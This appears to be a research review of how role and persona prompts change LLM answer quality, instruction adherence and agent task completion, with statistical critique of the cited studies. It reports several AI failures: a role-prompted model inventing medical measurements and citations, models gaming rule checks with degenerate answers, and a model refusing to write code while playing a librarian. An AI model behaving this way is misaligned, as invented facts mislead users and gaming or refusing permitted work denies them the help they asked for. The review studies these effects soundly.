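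The answer that passed is also flawed, because its expression, as printed, matches "13. Gehalt" and "13. Monats-Gehalt" but not "13. Monatsgehalt", the normal German spelling. The comma check could not detect this.

### Invented details

Ji and colleagues also scored whether answers contained specific claims, such as statistics, citations or named institutions, that nothing in the conversation supported. The judge did not check these claims against outside sources, so some of them may be true.

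Average scores barely changed. The largest fall was 0.12 on the five-point scale, for the smallest Qwen model, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. The difference was clearer for the six models with side-by-side comparisons, where the judge favored the role answer on this point only 22% to 36% of the time. The researchers also categorized 321 failures from about 7% of the answers the largest Qwen model gave in its role. A third of the failures involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, places or institutions.

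Their most extreme example is a request for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused and offered to write a modified version. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, including angles supposedly measured on X-rays. Later in the conversation it added a journal article by "Smith, J. A., & Doe, R. L." and the signature of a chief of orthotic engineering. With the role, the depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while the score for avoiding fabrication fell from 5.0 to 2.6. The refusal's full marks for avoiding fabrication were easy to earn because it didn't attempt the task. The request also called for details that the user probably hadn't supplied, so it invited some invention.

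In the four Qwen models, the fabrication score worsened by 7 to 8 points between the first and second exchanges and never recovered. The judge scored the whole conversation so far each time, so a statistic invented in the first answer still counted against the model in the fifth. The lack of recovery therefore means that invented details stayed in the text the models were working from, but it doesn't show that the models kept inventing new ones.

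### What answer length and the choice of judge change

Answers from role-prompted models were longer, especially with the Qwen models, and a longer answer has more room to satisfy a checklist. For the Qwen family, Ji and colleagues tested the effect of length by comparing only pairs of similar length and, separately, by adjusting for length in a regression. The gain in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.46 with the first method and 0.36 with the second. The gain in procedural fidelity shrank from 0.69 to about 0.2 with both, and the fall in the fabrication score disappeared.

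The role made the answers longer, and more than half of the gain in depth is associated with that extra length. A developer who adds the role still gets the whole gain, but asking for a more detailed answer might achieve much of it without a role.

Adjusting for length barely changed the role's estimated effect on adherence. Across all 33,000 constraints, the odds of obeying a constraint with the role were 0.124 times the odds without it, and 0.127 times after the adjustment. A program checked the constraints, so this result doesn't depend on the judge either.

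The quality scores depend on which model judges the answers. Ji and colleagues had four models judge the same 200 pairs of answers, all written by Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the change each judge attributed to the role, on the five-point scale.

| Judge | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Correctness | Consistency across turns | Avoiding fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
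| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

All four judges rated the role answers more complete, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated them hardly any deeper. They disagreed about whether the role made answers more or less correct and whether it made them more consistent. Three human annotators agreed well with the Qwen judge on depth in a separate set of 100 pairs, so its depth scores aren't just a quirk of that model.

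The table also has a discrepancy. The Qwen judge's scores give a gain in depth of 0.35 on these 200 pairs, but 0.96 for the same model on the full set. Given how much the gain varies between pairs, a random sample of 200 would almost never show a gain that low, so these pairs must differ from the rest in some way. Ji and colleagues don't explain how, and say only that the test was about direction, not size.

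### Is the loss in adherence really that large?

According to the appendices, Ji and colleagues appended identical constraint sentences to both prompts, so the constraints' position can't explain the loss. These sentences didn't mention the role, and the team removed combinations that contradicted each other or clashed with the task. Other explanations remain possible.

The results are suspiciously similar across models. Without a role, adherence ranged from 75% to 89%, but with one it fell to between 52% and 60% in every model. Six of the eight models, from three developers, lost between 32% and 34% of the answers that would otherwise have passed. A model with 4 billion parameters and one with 397 billion lost nearly the same proportion. This pattern could arise if about a third of the role prompts had a defect that no model could overcome, such as a role that implied its own output format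 and so conflicted with the added constraint. The effect could also be real, if certain constraints clash with a professional style whichever model is writing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 26% and 23%, which counts against a defect that affected every model equally. Ji and colleagues don't report whether the same prompts failed in all eight models, which would help to decide between these explanations.

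The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the loss. The analysis covers only tasks of "medium" or "high" discrimination, which the paper doesn't define. If these are tasks on which the two versions scored differently, the filter would have magnified the role's effects. For example, if half of all pairs showed no difference and the researchers removed them, a true loss of 10 points would appear as 20. Such a filter could also explain why the gain in depth was so much smaller on the 200 pairs, if those weren't filtered.

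The odds ratio of 0.124 is also puzzling. Average adherence in the eight models fell from 82% to 56%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.29. An analysis that accounts for differences between tasks or types of constraint can produce a more extreme ratio, but Ji and colleagues don't list what theirs accounted for, so the percentages are the safer guide to the size of the drop.

Opening lines may account for some of the failures. "As an analyst, I will provide..." breaks a ban on commas and would also break a rule requiring all lowercase. IFEval has a looser score that repeats each check with the first or last line removed, so some of these answers would pass, but Ji and colleagues report only the strict score. If openings are a large part of the problem, telling the model to begin directly might recover much of the loss.

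Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) also found a loss, but a smaller one, when models played fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?*, they gave seven models the roles of eight characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and tested them on IFBench, another set of constraints that a program checks. The models, even Gemini 2.5 Flash, were generally less accurate with a persona than without one. In conversations of up to about 100 rounds, most changes from the first round were too small to be statistically significant, but the gap between the persona and no-persona results remained in most rounds.

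The fictional-character prompts told the model to stay in character and let the character shape every response. Ordinary professional roles caused a larger loss, which is surprising because a phrase like "as a data scientist" would seem to interfere less with constraints. Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of IFBench. Small models satisfy only about a quarter of its prompts, so losing a third of those would lower the score by only 8 or 9 points. With fictional characters, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points with each step up in model size, but with professional roles it widened from 24.5 to 28.9 points as the Qwen models got larger.

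A model can take on a persona without following instructions less closely. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced personality traits in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by adjusting their internal activations. Adherence to instructions on IFEval rose by 11 to 15 points, from baselines between 34% and 48%. It rose whether they turned a trait such as extraversion up or down, so the personality probably wasn't the cause. The result is little evidence about the effect of role prompts, because the traits were induced without any role text.

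The evidence as a whole supports the claim that roles reduce adherence to instructions, but the estimate of 17 to 30 points is too uncertain to apply to an ordinary system prompt. In the sepsis example, the role was in the user's request, whereas developers usually put it in the system prompt.

### More depth, less clarity

Xiao and colleagues found that roles left GPT-4o mini's accuracy nearly unchanged. They also had their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the same answers on five other qualities, hiding which prompt had produced each one. The 1,140 questions covered medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and each called for a single response. For the last column of the table, a search program shortlisted some of the 38 detailed roles for each question, and Gemini Flash picked the most suitable one.

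| Score out of 5 | No role | Generic expert | Chosen detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The overall averages are nearly identical because the gains and losses cancel out. The detailed roles were written to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so some of the loss in clarity was to be expected. The generic role, just a line such as "You are an expert economist", still produced about two thirds of the detailed roles' gain in depth and half of their loss in clarity, so a role line can have this effect by itself, at least on GPT-4o mini.

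Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the chosen role averaged 4.40 overall and no role averaged 4.38. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the chosen role averaged 4.32 and no role 4.44. The chosen role also did better in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people asking for advice benefit from an expert's caution and structure, while people who want a concept explained are better off without the extra terminology and caveats. All these differences are small, and the researchers created the questions for the experiment rather than collecting them from users.

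The detailed roles also made answers longer, so the judge may have rated them deeper only because of their length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judge models, but in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favored padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model preferred shorter ones. If Claude Haiku 4.5 shares that preference, length alone wouldn't have raised the depth scores it gave. Judges also gave expert personas higher marks for writing and information extraction in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

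### Why a judge and a rule check can rank answers in opposite order

Items on a depth checklist mostly give credit for including something, such as a trade-off or an unusual case. One good sentence earns the credit, and later text doesn't remove it. A ban on commas applies to every sentence, so a single comma fails the whole answer. Adding an explanation can therefore raise an answer's depth score and lower its score for following instructions.

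If an answer has ten sentences, each with an independent 2% chance of breaking a constraint, the whole answer passes 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the time. If a role leads the model to write more elaborate sentences, each with a 6% chance of breaking the constraint, the answer passes only 54% of the time. This 28-point drop is close to the average fall that Ji and colleagues measured. Because the number of sentences stays the same, this would explain how adherence could fall so far even after they adjusted for length.

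Their two measures are also designed not to overlap. The researchers told the judge to disregard formal constraints, which are all the program can check. The program therefore passes a bare regular expression that misses the usual spelling and fails a helpful explanation that contains four commas.

The reverse problem appears when answers are scored only by a rule check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) did not test roles, but it had three strong models judge the quality of answers to requests from IFBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality. Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Training small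 models to satisfy constraints raised their average pass rate from 27% to 45%, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

Which of two answers is better depends on the consequences of breaking a constraint. A deeper answer in the wrong format is useless if another program reads the output and rejects anything that isn't valid JSON, but a few forbidden commas may not matter at all when the reader is a person.

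## Do roles change how often tool-using agents complete their tasks?

Few experiments have directly measured how a role affects the share of tasks an agent completes. The one that tested the most roles found drops of up to 26 points when agents took on irrelevant demographic roles, but it used so few tasks that chance could explain many of its results. In a newer experiment, a long professional profile lowered completion by 10 points, largely because agents ran out of tokens or time. Neither experiment shows whether a short, fitting role such as "You are a senior software engineer" helps an agent complete its tasks, and none of their tasks lasted hours.

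### 23 roles on five benchmarks

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 roles: three genders, six races or regions of origin, six religions and eight occupations, from laborer to CEO. They put two messages before each task, except in the baseline, which had neither. In the first, the user told the model "From now on, you are a [ROLE]" and added some context about the role. In the second, the model offered its help and invited the user to ask a question.

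*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also includes all five benchmarks in a larger collection. The table gives the size of each test set in that collection and the typical number of turns per task.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a text simulation, such as putting a pan on a table | 50 | 35 |
| Card game | Commands a team of four fish in battles against a simple program | 20 | 30 |
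| Operating system | Runs Linux commands to answer questions or change files | 144 | 8 |
| Database | Writes SQL to look up or change records | 300 | 5 |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated store and buys a product that fits a request | 200 | 5 |

Cao and colleagues published full results only for the six race and origin roles. The next table gives each model's baseline score, with the lowest and highest scores among those roles in brackets.

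| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1–70.9) | 71.2 (45.0–77.0) | 61.7 (37.9–57.9) |
| ALFWorld | 52.0 (46.0–56.0) | 86.0 (86.0–92.0) | 72.0 (70.0–76.0) |
| Operating system | 34.0 (31.9–38.2) | 31.9 (31.9–38.2) | 45.8 (43.1–49.3) |
| Database | 50.7 (48.0–51.3) | 33.7 (32.7–33.7) | 55.7 (54.3–56.7) |
| WebShop | 58.2 (57.2–58.9) | 57.0 (56.7–58.5) | 60.6 (60.2–63.6) |

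The largest drop, 26.2 points, came when DeepSeek-V3 played the card game as someone "from Africa". Qwen3 lost 23.8 points in the same game with the role "White". On ALFWorld, some scores rose and others fell, and DeepSeek-V3 scored at or above its baseline with all six of these roles. Database scores fell by at most 2.7 points, and WebShop scores by at most 1 point.

Cao and colleagues interpret the changes as social stereotypes that interfere with the agents' decisions. They write on their workshop poster that the changes "are not random fluctuations but consistent, patterned failures". They report no significance test in either the paper or the poster. The design allows 345 comparisons with a baseline (23 roles, three models and five benchmarks), and about 17 would pass a test at the 5% level even if no role had any effect.

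### Two or three household chores

Every ALFWorld score in the paper's main table is an even number, which is consistent with a test of 50 tasks, each worth 2 percentage points. A score of 52% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 4-point change, or two tasks, could easily be due to chance.

That standard error overstates the noise in a comparison, because the agents attempted the same tasks with and without each role. But even if every changed outcome goes in the same direction, a role must change at least six to pass a 5% significance test. Five fair coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time, and six do so about 3% of the time. Six tasks are 12 points on ALFWorld, so no smaller shift there could pass, and the largest in the main table is 6 points.

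The claims about stereotypes rest on differences of a few tasks. Cao and colleagues report that on ALFWorld's household chores, GPT-4o-mini scored 88% of its baseline with a male persona, 108% with a female persona and 112% with a non-binary persona. Compared with the baseline, that is three fewer tasks completed, two more and three more, respectively. They also mention ALFWorld shifts of up to 14%. If they mean percentage points, that is seven tasks, which would not be unusual for the largest of 69 comparisons.

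### How many card games?

The card game deserves more attention because its drops are much larger. Cao and colleagues don't say how many games they played, but they probably used the 20 in Liu and colleagues' test set. Their operating-system, database and ALFWorld scores fit the sizes of that paper's test sets, which have 144, 300 and 50 tasks.

The score in this game weights win rate at 70% and damage done to the other team at 30%. Over 20 games, the win rate alone gives a typical score a standard error of more than 7 points, and the damage term could raise it to about 9. The difference between two such scores therefore has a standard error of 10 to 13 points, and a drop of 26 points is two to two and a half times that. This would be fairly strong evidence if Cao and colleagues had compared only one role with the baseline, but they made 69 card-game comparisons, and chance could easily produce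 one drop that large among them. If they played 20 games in each of the game's two versions, rather than 20 in total, the standard errors would be about 30% smaller and the largest drop would be much harder to explain by chance.

Cao and colleagues used deterministic settings, so the model should give the same output for the same input. The results are still noisy because the game itself involves chance. For example, some fish have a 30% chance of avoiding any attack.

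The average over roles is better evidence than the largest drop. Of the 18 card-game scores for race and origin, 17 are below the baseline, and the average drop is 12 points. The 18 comparisons aren't independent, because each model's six roles share one baseline score, and a baseline that was high by chance would make all six look harmful. A rough estimate that allows for this takes the spread between roles, about 8 points within each model, as the noise in a single score. This gives the average drop a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop this large would occur by chance around 3% of the time.

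That is suggestive, but Cao and colleagues may have printed the race and origin results in full because the drops were large, as they describe these results as some of the most severe. Models also did better than their baselines in some other roles. DeepSeek-V3 did so as a Jewish person and as a follower of Chinese traditional religion, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on strategic tasks as a Christian.

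The 8-point spread does little to support the stereotype explanation, because with 20 games per role, chance would produce a spread of about that size even if all six roles had the same effect. The results give some reason to think that the added messages hurt the agents' play, but hardly any to think that "from Africa" hurt it more than "from Europe".

### The help-desk message

There was no placebo prefix, so something other than the role could have caused a drop. Every role came with the same reply from the model, an offer to answer questions that didn't mention the role. An agent given a role therefore started a card game with a help-desk exchange at the top of its record, which the baseline agent didn't have. Such generic replies can change scores by themselves, as they did when Kong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5. A fair control would keep both the role message and the reply, but replace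 the role with an uninformative one, such as "From now on, you are an assistant."

In the card game, Liu and colleagues also declare the agent the loser if it fails five times to produce a legal move in the required format. A prefix that made the model chattier could therefore make it lose more games without making its strategy any worse. Roles also led chatbots to break format rules in the experiment by Ji and colleagues. But the database benchmark is just as strict about format, and scores there hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation. Records of why each game ended would help test it, but Cao and colleagues report only scores.

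Most of the 23 roles have nothing to do with the tasks. The exception is "developer", which suits the operating-system and database tasks about as well as any role could. But the paper breaks down results by occupation only for household chores, where Qwen3 did poorly as a developer and best as a student. The experiment could have tested whether a fitting role helps an agent, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

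### A 2,500-word bioinformatician

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested a role suited to the task on a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the role came with detailed instructions for the work. Scientific Agents is a public collection of 503 professional profiles for AI agents, with a median length of about 2,500 words. The bioinformatics profile opens with "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and then covers methods, software, common errors and a checklist for finished work.

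The agents worked on 60 problems from BioMysteryBench. Each problem was a hard question about an anonymized biological dataset. The agents had a command line, file tools and internet access. Each run could last up to 35 minutes and use up to 600,000 tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote on every turn. Kassis ran each problem three times with the profile and three times with "You are a helpful assistant", and scored the answers with fixed rules.

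Agents with the profile solved 46.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for the baseline. The 95% interval for the difference is a loss of 3.3 to 16.7 percentage points. Agents with the profile solved seven fewer problems than the baseline in the first round, 11 fewer in the second and the same number in the third, so running each problem only once could have shown a large harm or none.

Most of the gap seems to come from the limits on tokens and time. Agents with the profile hit a limit in 88 of 180 runs, against 61 for the baseline. They had 27 more unfinished runs but only 18 fewer solved runs. In the first round, agents that finished in time solved about 88% of their problems in both conditions. This doesn't prove that the agents reasoned equally well, since the runs that finished were probably the easier ones and the profile affected which runs finished.

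The software resent the whole profile to the model on every turn. A median-length profile is about 4,800 tokens, so over 40 turns it would use roughly 190,000 tokens, almost a third of the allowance. A developer with no such limit might see a higher bill instead of a lower completion rate. Kassis also notes that runs shared containers, so software or temporary files left by one run could have affected a later one.

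A bare role line would add only a few tokens per turn and would avoid this problem. Kassis tested the profiles' opening sentences alone, but only on written questions without tools. Across 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks, the full profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline and 0.5 points below the opening sentence, so the opening sentence and the baseline scored almost the same. This extends the null results on expert personas to a 2026 model. Kassis did not compare the opening sentence with the baseline on the 60 tool-using problems, which is the comparison that would matter most to agent builders.

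On one benchmark of written questions, errors at the model's provider caused 27.9% of first calls to fail with the baseline prompt, compared with 14.3% with the opening role sentence and 1.2% with the full profile. Kassis retried the failed calls before comparing accuracy. Counting them as wrong answers would have credited the role sentence with a gain of perhaps 8 to 10 points unrelated to answer quality. The cause of the difference in failure rates is unknown, but agents make many calls per task, so anyone comparing prompts should log such failures separately.

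Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles. The negative result is more credible because the company had a reason to hope for a positive one, but nobody else can check the raw logs.

### Coding with a famous name, or as a librarian

Kassis (2026) also tested coding agents in *mimeo*, this time giving them the identities of well-known experts such as AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent reviewed four engineering tasks that contained planted problems. It was given no added text, a one-line persona naming the expert, or one of two kinds of longer profile. It found 94% to 97% of the problems in every condition. The agent with no added text already found at least 95%, so no role could have improved its score by more than about 5 points, and we can learn little from the experiment about harder work.

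Another result from the same work suggests why a role might have less effect on an agent than on a chatbot. Other models tried to guess which of four experts the agent was imitating. They did far better than chance on short questions with the one-line persona, but their success rate fell by 20 points when the prompt also included about 7,000 characters of task material. Files and command output soon add far more than that to an agent's record. However, the guesses measured how recognizable the answers were, and a role that is no longer recognizable could still affect the agent's decisions.

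A role that clashes with the task can hurt performance more. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 12 programming tasks and registered their main hypotheses in advance. The models answered in a single reply, without tools, so the study did not test agents. Each persona was a biography several paragraphs long: a thorough engineer called Maya, a minimalist engineer called Ron, and a research librarian called Linnea. The table shows the average share of software tests that the code passed.

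| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 87% | 96% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 90% | 96% |
| Linnea, research librarian | 67% | 95% |

Neither engineer persona improved the code, although the baselines left little room for improvement. The Ron persona made Claude's replies 30% shorter, but Ron's biography mentions that his code tends to be short, which works as an instruction to be brief.

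As Linnea, Claude included a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and wrote no code in 12. If those 12 replies had scored the baseline average, its score as Linnea would have been about 86%, so missing code explains roughly three quarters of the drop. GPT-5.5 never did either. The biography contained no instruction to avoid programming. Salomon and colleagues had not registered a hypothesis about this pattern and noticed it only after reading the replies, but it is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 60.

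It is unclear whether an agent would behave the same way. It might decline at the first step and end the run, or it might add a disclaimer and then do the work. The first possibility is worth checking because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused requests outside its assigned field.

### Roles that never vary

Standard agent benchmarks could easily be used to test this, but they usually include a role in the prompt for every run. The prompt for customer-service tasks in *τ²-Bench* (2025) opens with "You are a customer service agent". *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares different tools, planning methods and ways of managing context, and its prompt describes the model as a code agent working in a local repository. Because all the agents in such tests have the role, their scores can't show its effect. Liu and colleagues' operating-system prompt also begins by describing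 the model as "an assistant that will act like a person". If Cao and colleagues kept that line, their baseline for those tasks already included a role, and their prefix added a second one.

Other experiments vary a persona but don't test how an agent's role affects task completion. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), the persona belongs to the simulated user who requests the work, not to the agent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) changes only the personality file of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and studies their behavior on a social network. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses an investigation game to test whether a persona's effects carry over to a different setting.

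*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a little evidence on tool use itself. It measures the probability that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, begins its reply with a tool call. When the prompt contained only a formatting template, the model did so almost every time, even for requests worded as analysis rather than as something to carry out. Adding "role instructions" cut the probability for those requests from 99.5% to 41%, but only from 100% to 95% for neutrally worded ones. The role text made the model more selective, but it may have contained more than a statement of identity, and neither prompt described any tools. Choosing when to call a tool is also only one step in completing a task.

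No published experiment appears to have varied only the role line and measured agents' completion rates on tasks that last hours. The nearest is an extra test in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which Claude Code agents lived on a simulated island for 30 hours. The researchers reran five agents without their persona file and with a system prompt cut down to little more than the location of their workspace. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. The test had only five agents and no assigned task, so it can't show whether a persona affects completion, but it suggests that an agent's model and surroundings can affect how it spends a long run more than its persona does.

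## Does an assigned personality steer an agent when the task changes?

Developers often write a personality for one agent and copy it into another that does a different job. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava used short investigation games to test whether a personality still works after such a change. A game's story affected the agent's behavior much more than the assigned personality did. Within one story, personality still made a large difference, even to whether the agent solved the case. But most personalities didn't produce the same habits from one story to another, at least with two of the three models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

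### One investigation, three stories

The three games share the same choices and limits. In the first, the agent plays a 10th-grade student investigating a disease outbreak on an island. In the second, it plays a support engineer handling an urgent IT fault, and in the third, a detective investigating a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, in which the agent first names the general type of problem and then narrows it down to the treatment, the repair or the thief's method.

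On each turn, the agent either reads a document, talks to a character, runs a test or moves to another place. It can use each source only once per stage, and each stage has a turn limit. Between stages, the software clears the agent's memory and passes on only its last answer.

The ten personalities came from research on learning styles. One learner prefers conversation, another likes hands-on tests, and a third skims and trusts first impressions. Each personality consisted of a short description and a one- or two-sentence reminder at each stage. This wording stayed the same in every game. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven cases of every game three times with every personality, for 1,890 sessions in total.

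### How much the story mattered

Wang and colleagues measured influence with eta squared (η²), the share of the total variation in a measure that is associated with one factor. Suppose two personalities play two of the games, and talking makes up these shares of their actions:

| | Disease | IT fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 45% | 15% |
| Bookish | 35% | 5% |

The share averages 25% overall. The story moves it 15 points above or below that average, and the personality moves it 5 points. Variance uses squared distances, so the story contributes 225 and the personality 25, which gives η² values of 0.9 and 0.1. The story therefore explains nine times as much variance as the personality, although its effect is only three times as large.

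In the real experiment, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the personality did, so its typical effect was about two to six times as large. Personality explained more than the story only for Llama's movement between places, at 25% of the variance compared with 21%.

The next table shows each action's share in each game, with the range across the three models. Moving accounts for the rest.

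| Action | Disease | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

The researchers call these tendencies narrative priors, meaning habits that a story triggers regardless of the available choices. They think models learn them from text that pairs medicine with consultation and IT with documentation, but they didn't check this against any training data. An earlier paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), put the same games into five settings, from business to a chat between friends, and the setting affected the models' choices.

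Two further tests with GPT-4o support the idea. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, none of the three tendencies weakened, so the verbs weren't the cause. They also built a fourth game, set in a kitchen, and predicted that agents would talk more there than their average across the other three. The agents did, by 21% to 18%, but the very low IT figure pulled that average down and made the prediction easy to meet.

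The story may explain less of the variance than these figures suggest, because the role changed along with it. An agent that plays a 10th-grade student may ask more questions than one that plays an engineer, and no session put the engineer on the island, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the story. The IT game also has five characters and the others seven, which could account for a little of the gap in talking but not a fourfold one. And η² depends on which alternatives the experimenters chose. The ten learning styles are fairly similar, and adding a personality that made the agent refuse to speak to anyone would have increased personality's share of the variance.

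### Strong in one story, hard to recognize in the next

In the disease game with Llama, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the ten personalities, with 21 sessions each, a far wider range than Cao and colleagues found with demographic roles. The chi-squared statistic is 92.3 over 210 sessions, which implies that personality accounted for about 44% of the variation in success. However, no agent played without a personality, so it is unclear whether the best personalities improved success or the worst ones only reduced it.

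The researchers tested whether a personality affected behavior the same way in every story by training a classifier to identify it from 16 measures of behavior, such as the share of talking and the number of places visited. Within one story, the classifier was right 32% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When it was trained on one story and tested on another, it was right 10.4% of the time, about what chance would give.

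That figure exaggerates the loss. The classifier trained on the IT game assigned 97% of the disease sessions to the learner who prefers conversation, presumably because every personality talked more in the disease game. It would therefore fail to identify a personality even if that personality remained the most talkative of the ten in both games.

### The consistency index and behavioral anchors

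The behavioral consistency index (BCI) avoids this problem by comparing each personality with the others in the same game. For each of the 16 measures, the researchers calculated

> *z* = (personality's score − game average) / game's standard deviation

This gives each personality a profile of 16 *z*-scores per game. The index is the average correlation between its profiles:

> BCI = (*r*(disease, IT) + *r*(disease, theft) + *r*(IT, theft)) / 3

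A personality that departs from the average in exactly the same way in every game has an index of 1. With Llama, the learner who prefers conversation had correlations of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.81, for an index of 0.80. When the researchers shuffled the personality labels at random, only 5% of the results exceeded 0.33. At least five of Llama's ten personalities exceeded that threshold, but only one of GPT-OSS's did, and none of GPT-4o's. The confident, decisive learner scored 0.73 with Llama and −0.15 with GPT-OSS, so a personality that carries over well with one model may not with another.

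Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call behavioral anchors. They informally describe an anchor as wording that names an action the agent can take. "Conversation" refers to talking, for example, while "high-level thinking" doesn't refer to any available action. For their calculations, however, they counted anchors in the agent's behavior. A measure counts as an anchor if the personality's score on it is more than 0.3 standard deviations from the average, in the same direction, in all three games. With Llama, the learner who prefers conversation had six anchors and the big-picture thinker had none. Across the 30 combinations of model and personality, the number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in the index.

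Part of that link is automatic, because both numbers come from the same *z*-scores. A personality that deviates in the same direction on many measures will tend to have similar profiles. Counting action words in the descriptions avoids this circularity. The count did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognized a personality in a new story, but the correlations were positive, between 0.38 and 0.55, and ten personalities are too few to rule out a real link. Action words clearly don't explain all the differences in consistency. The quick skimmer ranked second for consistency with no action words in its description, while the learner who wants to cover every source had four and ranked ninth, perhaps because those words covered every action at once.

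The researchers also suggest selecting personalities by their index. When they kept only the five most consistent, the classifier's accuracy across stories doubled to 21%. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 20% if that answer is one of the five. Accuracy was only 13% on random sets of five, but half of all such sets leave out this classifier's usual answer, the learner who prefers conversation. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that selection works.

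### Taking out the action words

In an experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers tested the wording by rewriting the conversation-loving personality without the words "conversation" and "discussion". The new version began "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". Each version played 63 sessions, and the index fell from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the new version.

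The percentage is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from 0.04 to 0.38, or from about a fifth of the original score to more than all of it. The original score was already below the 0.33 threshold, and most of the fall came from one pair of games, IT and theft, where the correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22. Agents with the rewritten personality still talked more than average in every story, but by a smaller margin.

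Besides changing the action words, the rewrite replaced plain English with jargon and replaced the reminder to "start with conversations", which is an instruction rather than a trait. A fairer comparison would use a plain but vague phrase, such as "likes to work things out with other people".

A second rewrite, of the learner who covers every source, lowered the index from 0.86 to 0.37. But that personality's index was about zero with GPT-4o in the main results, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The two rewrites make it likely that naming an action helps a habit carry over, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

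Work on newer models suggests that vague traits can still have an effect. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro decided when to operate on patients with spinal disease. They described an avoidant department head either through rules of conduct or through traits alone, such as an anxious temperament. The traits had 76% of the rules' effect on how often the agent chose to operate immediately. But the rules also told the agent to involve the family in the decision, and it did so in 78% of runs with the rules and only 7.5% with the traits. All the cases concerned one disease, so the study did not test transfer.

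### Rewriting a vague personality as actions

The big-picture thinker's description begins "Focuses on overall concepts and patterns rather than specific details". An agent could follow this by skimming every document or by asking someone for an overview, which leaves plenty of room for the story to decide. A version built from the games' own actions might read:

> At each stage, first read one document that describes the whole situation. Then talk to two people in different places and ask each how the parts fit together. Run a test only if you still have two possible explanations.

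Each sentence names an action the agent can take, and "in different places" requires it to move. A developer can check compliance by counting actions in the trajectory, which isn't possible with "focuses on overall concepts". However, the new version is a procedure, so its benefits would not be evidence that personalities work. It also depends on the next task offering the same actions. A coding agent with nobody to talk to would need a different second sentence, such as "Find two places where the program calls this function, and read both."

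Even direct orders didn't cancel the story's influence. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to reading, talking or testing. The chosen action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and game, but its share still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points. In the theft game, the order to test had no effect, possibly because GPT-4o could use each test only once per stage and ran out. The researchers instead suggest that the detective story had already pushed testing to its limit, but GPT-4o was spending less than a fifth of its actions on tests.

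### Beyond short investigations

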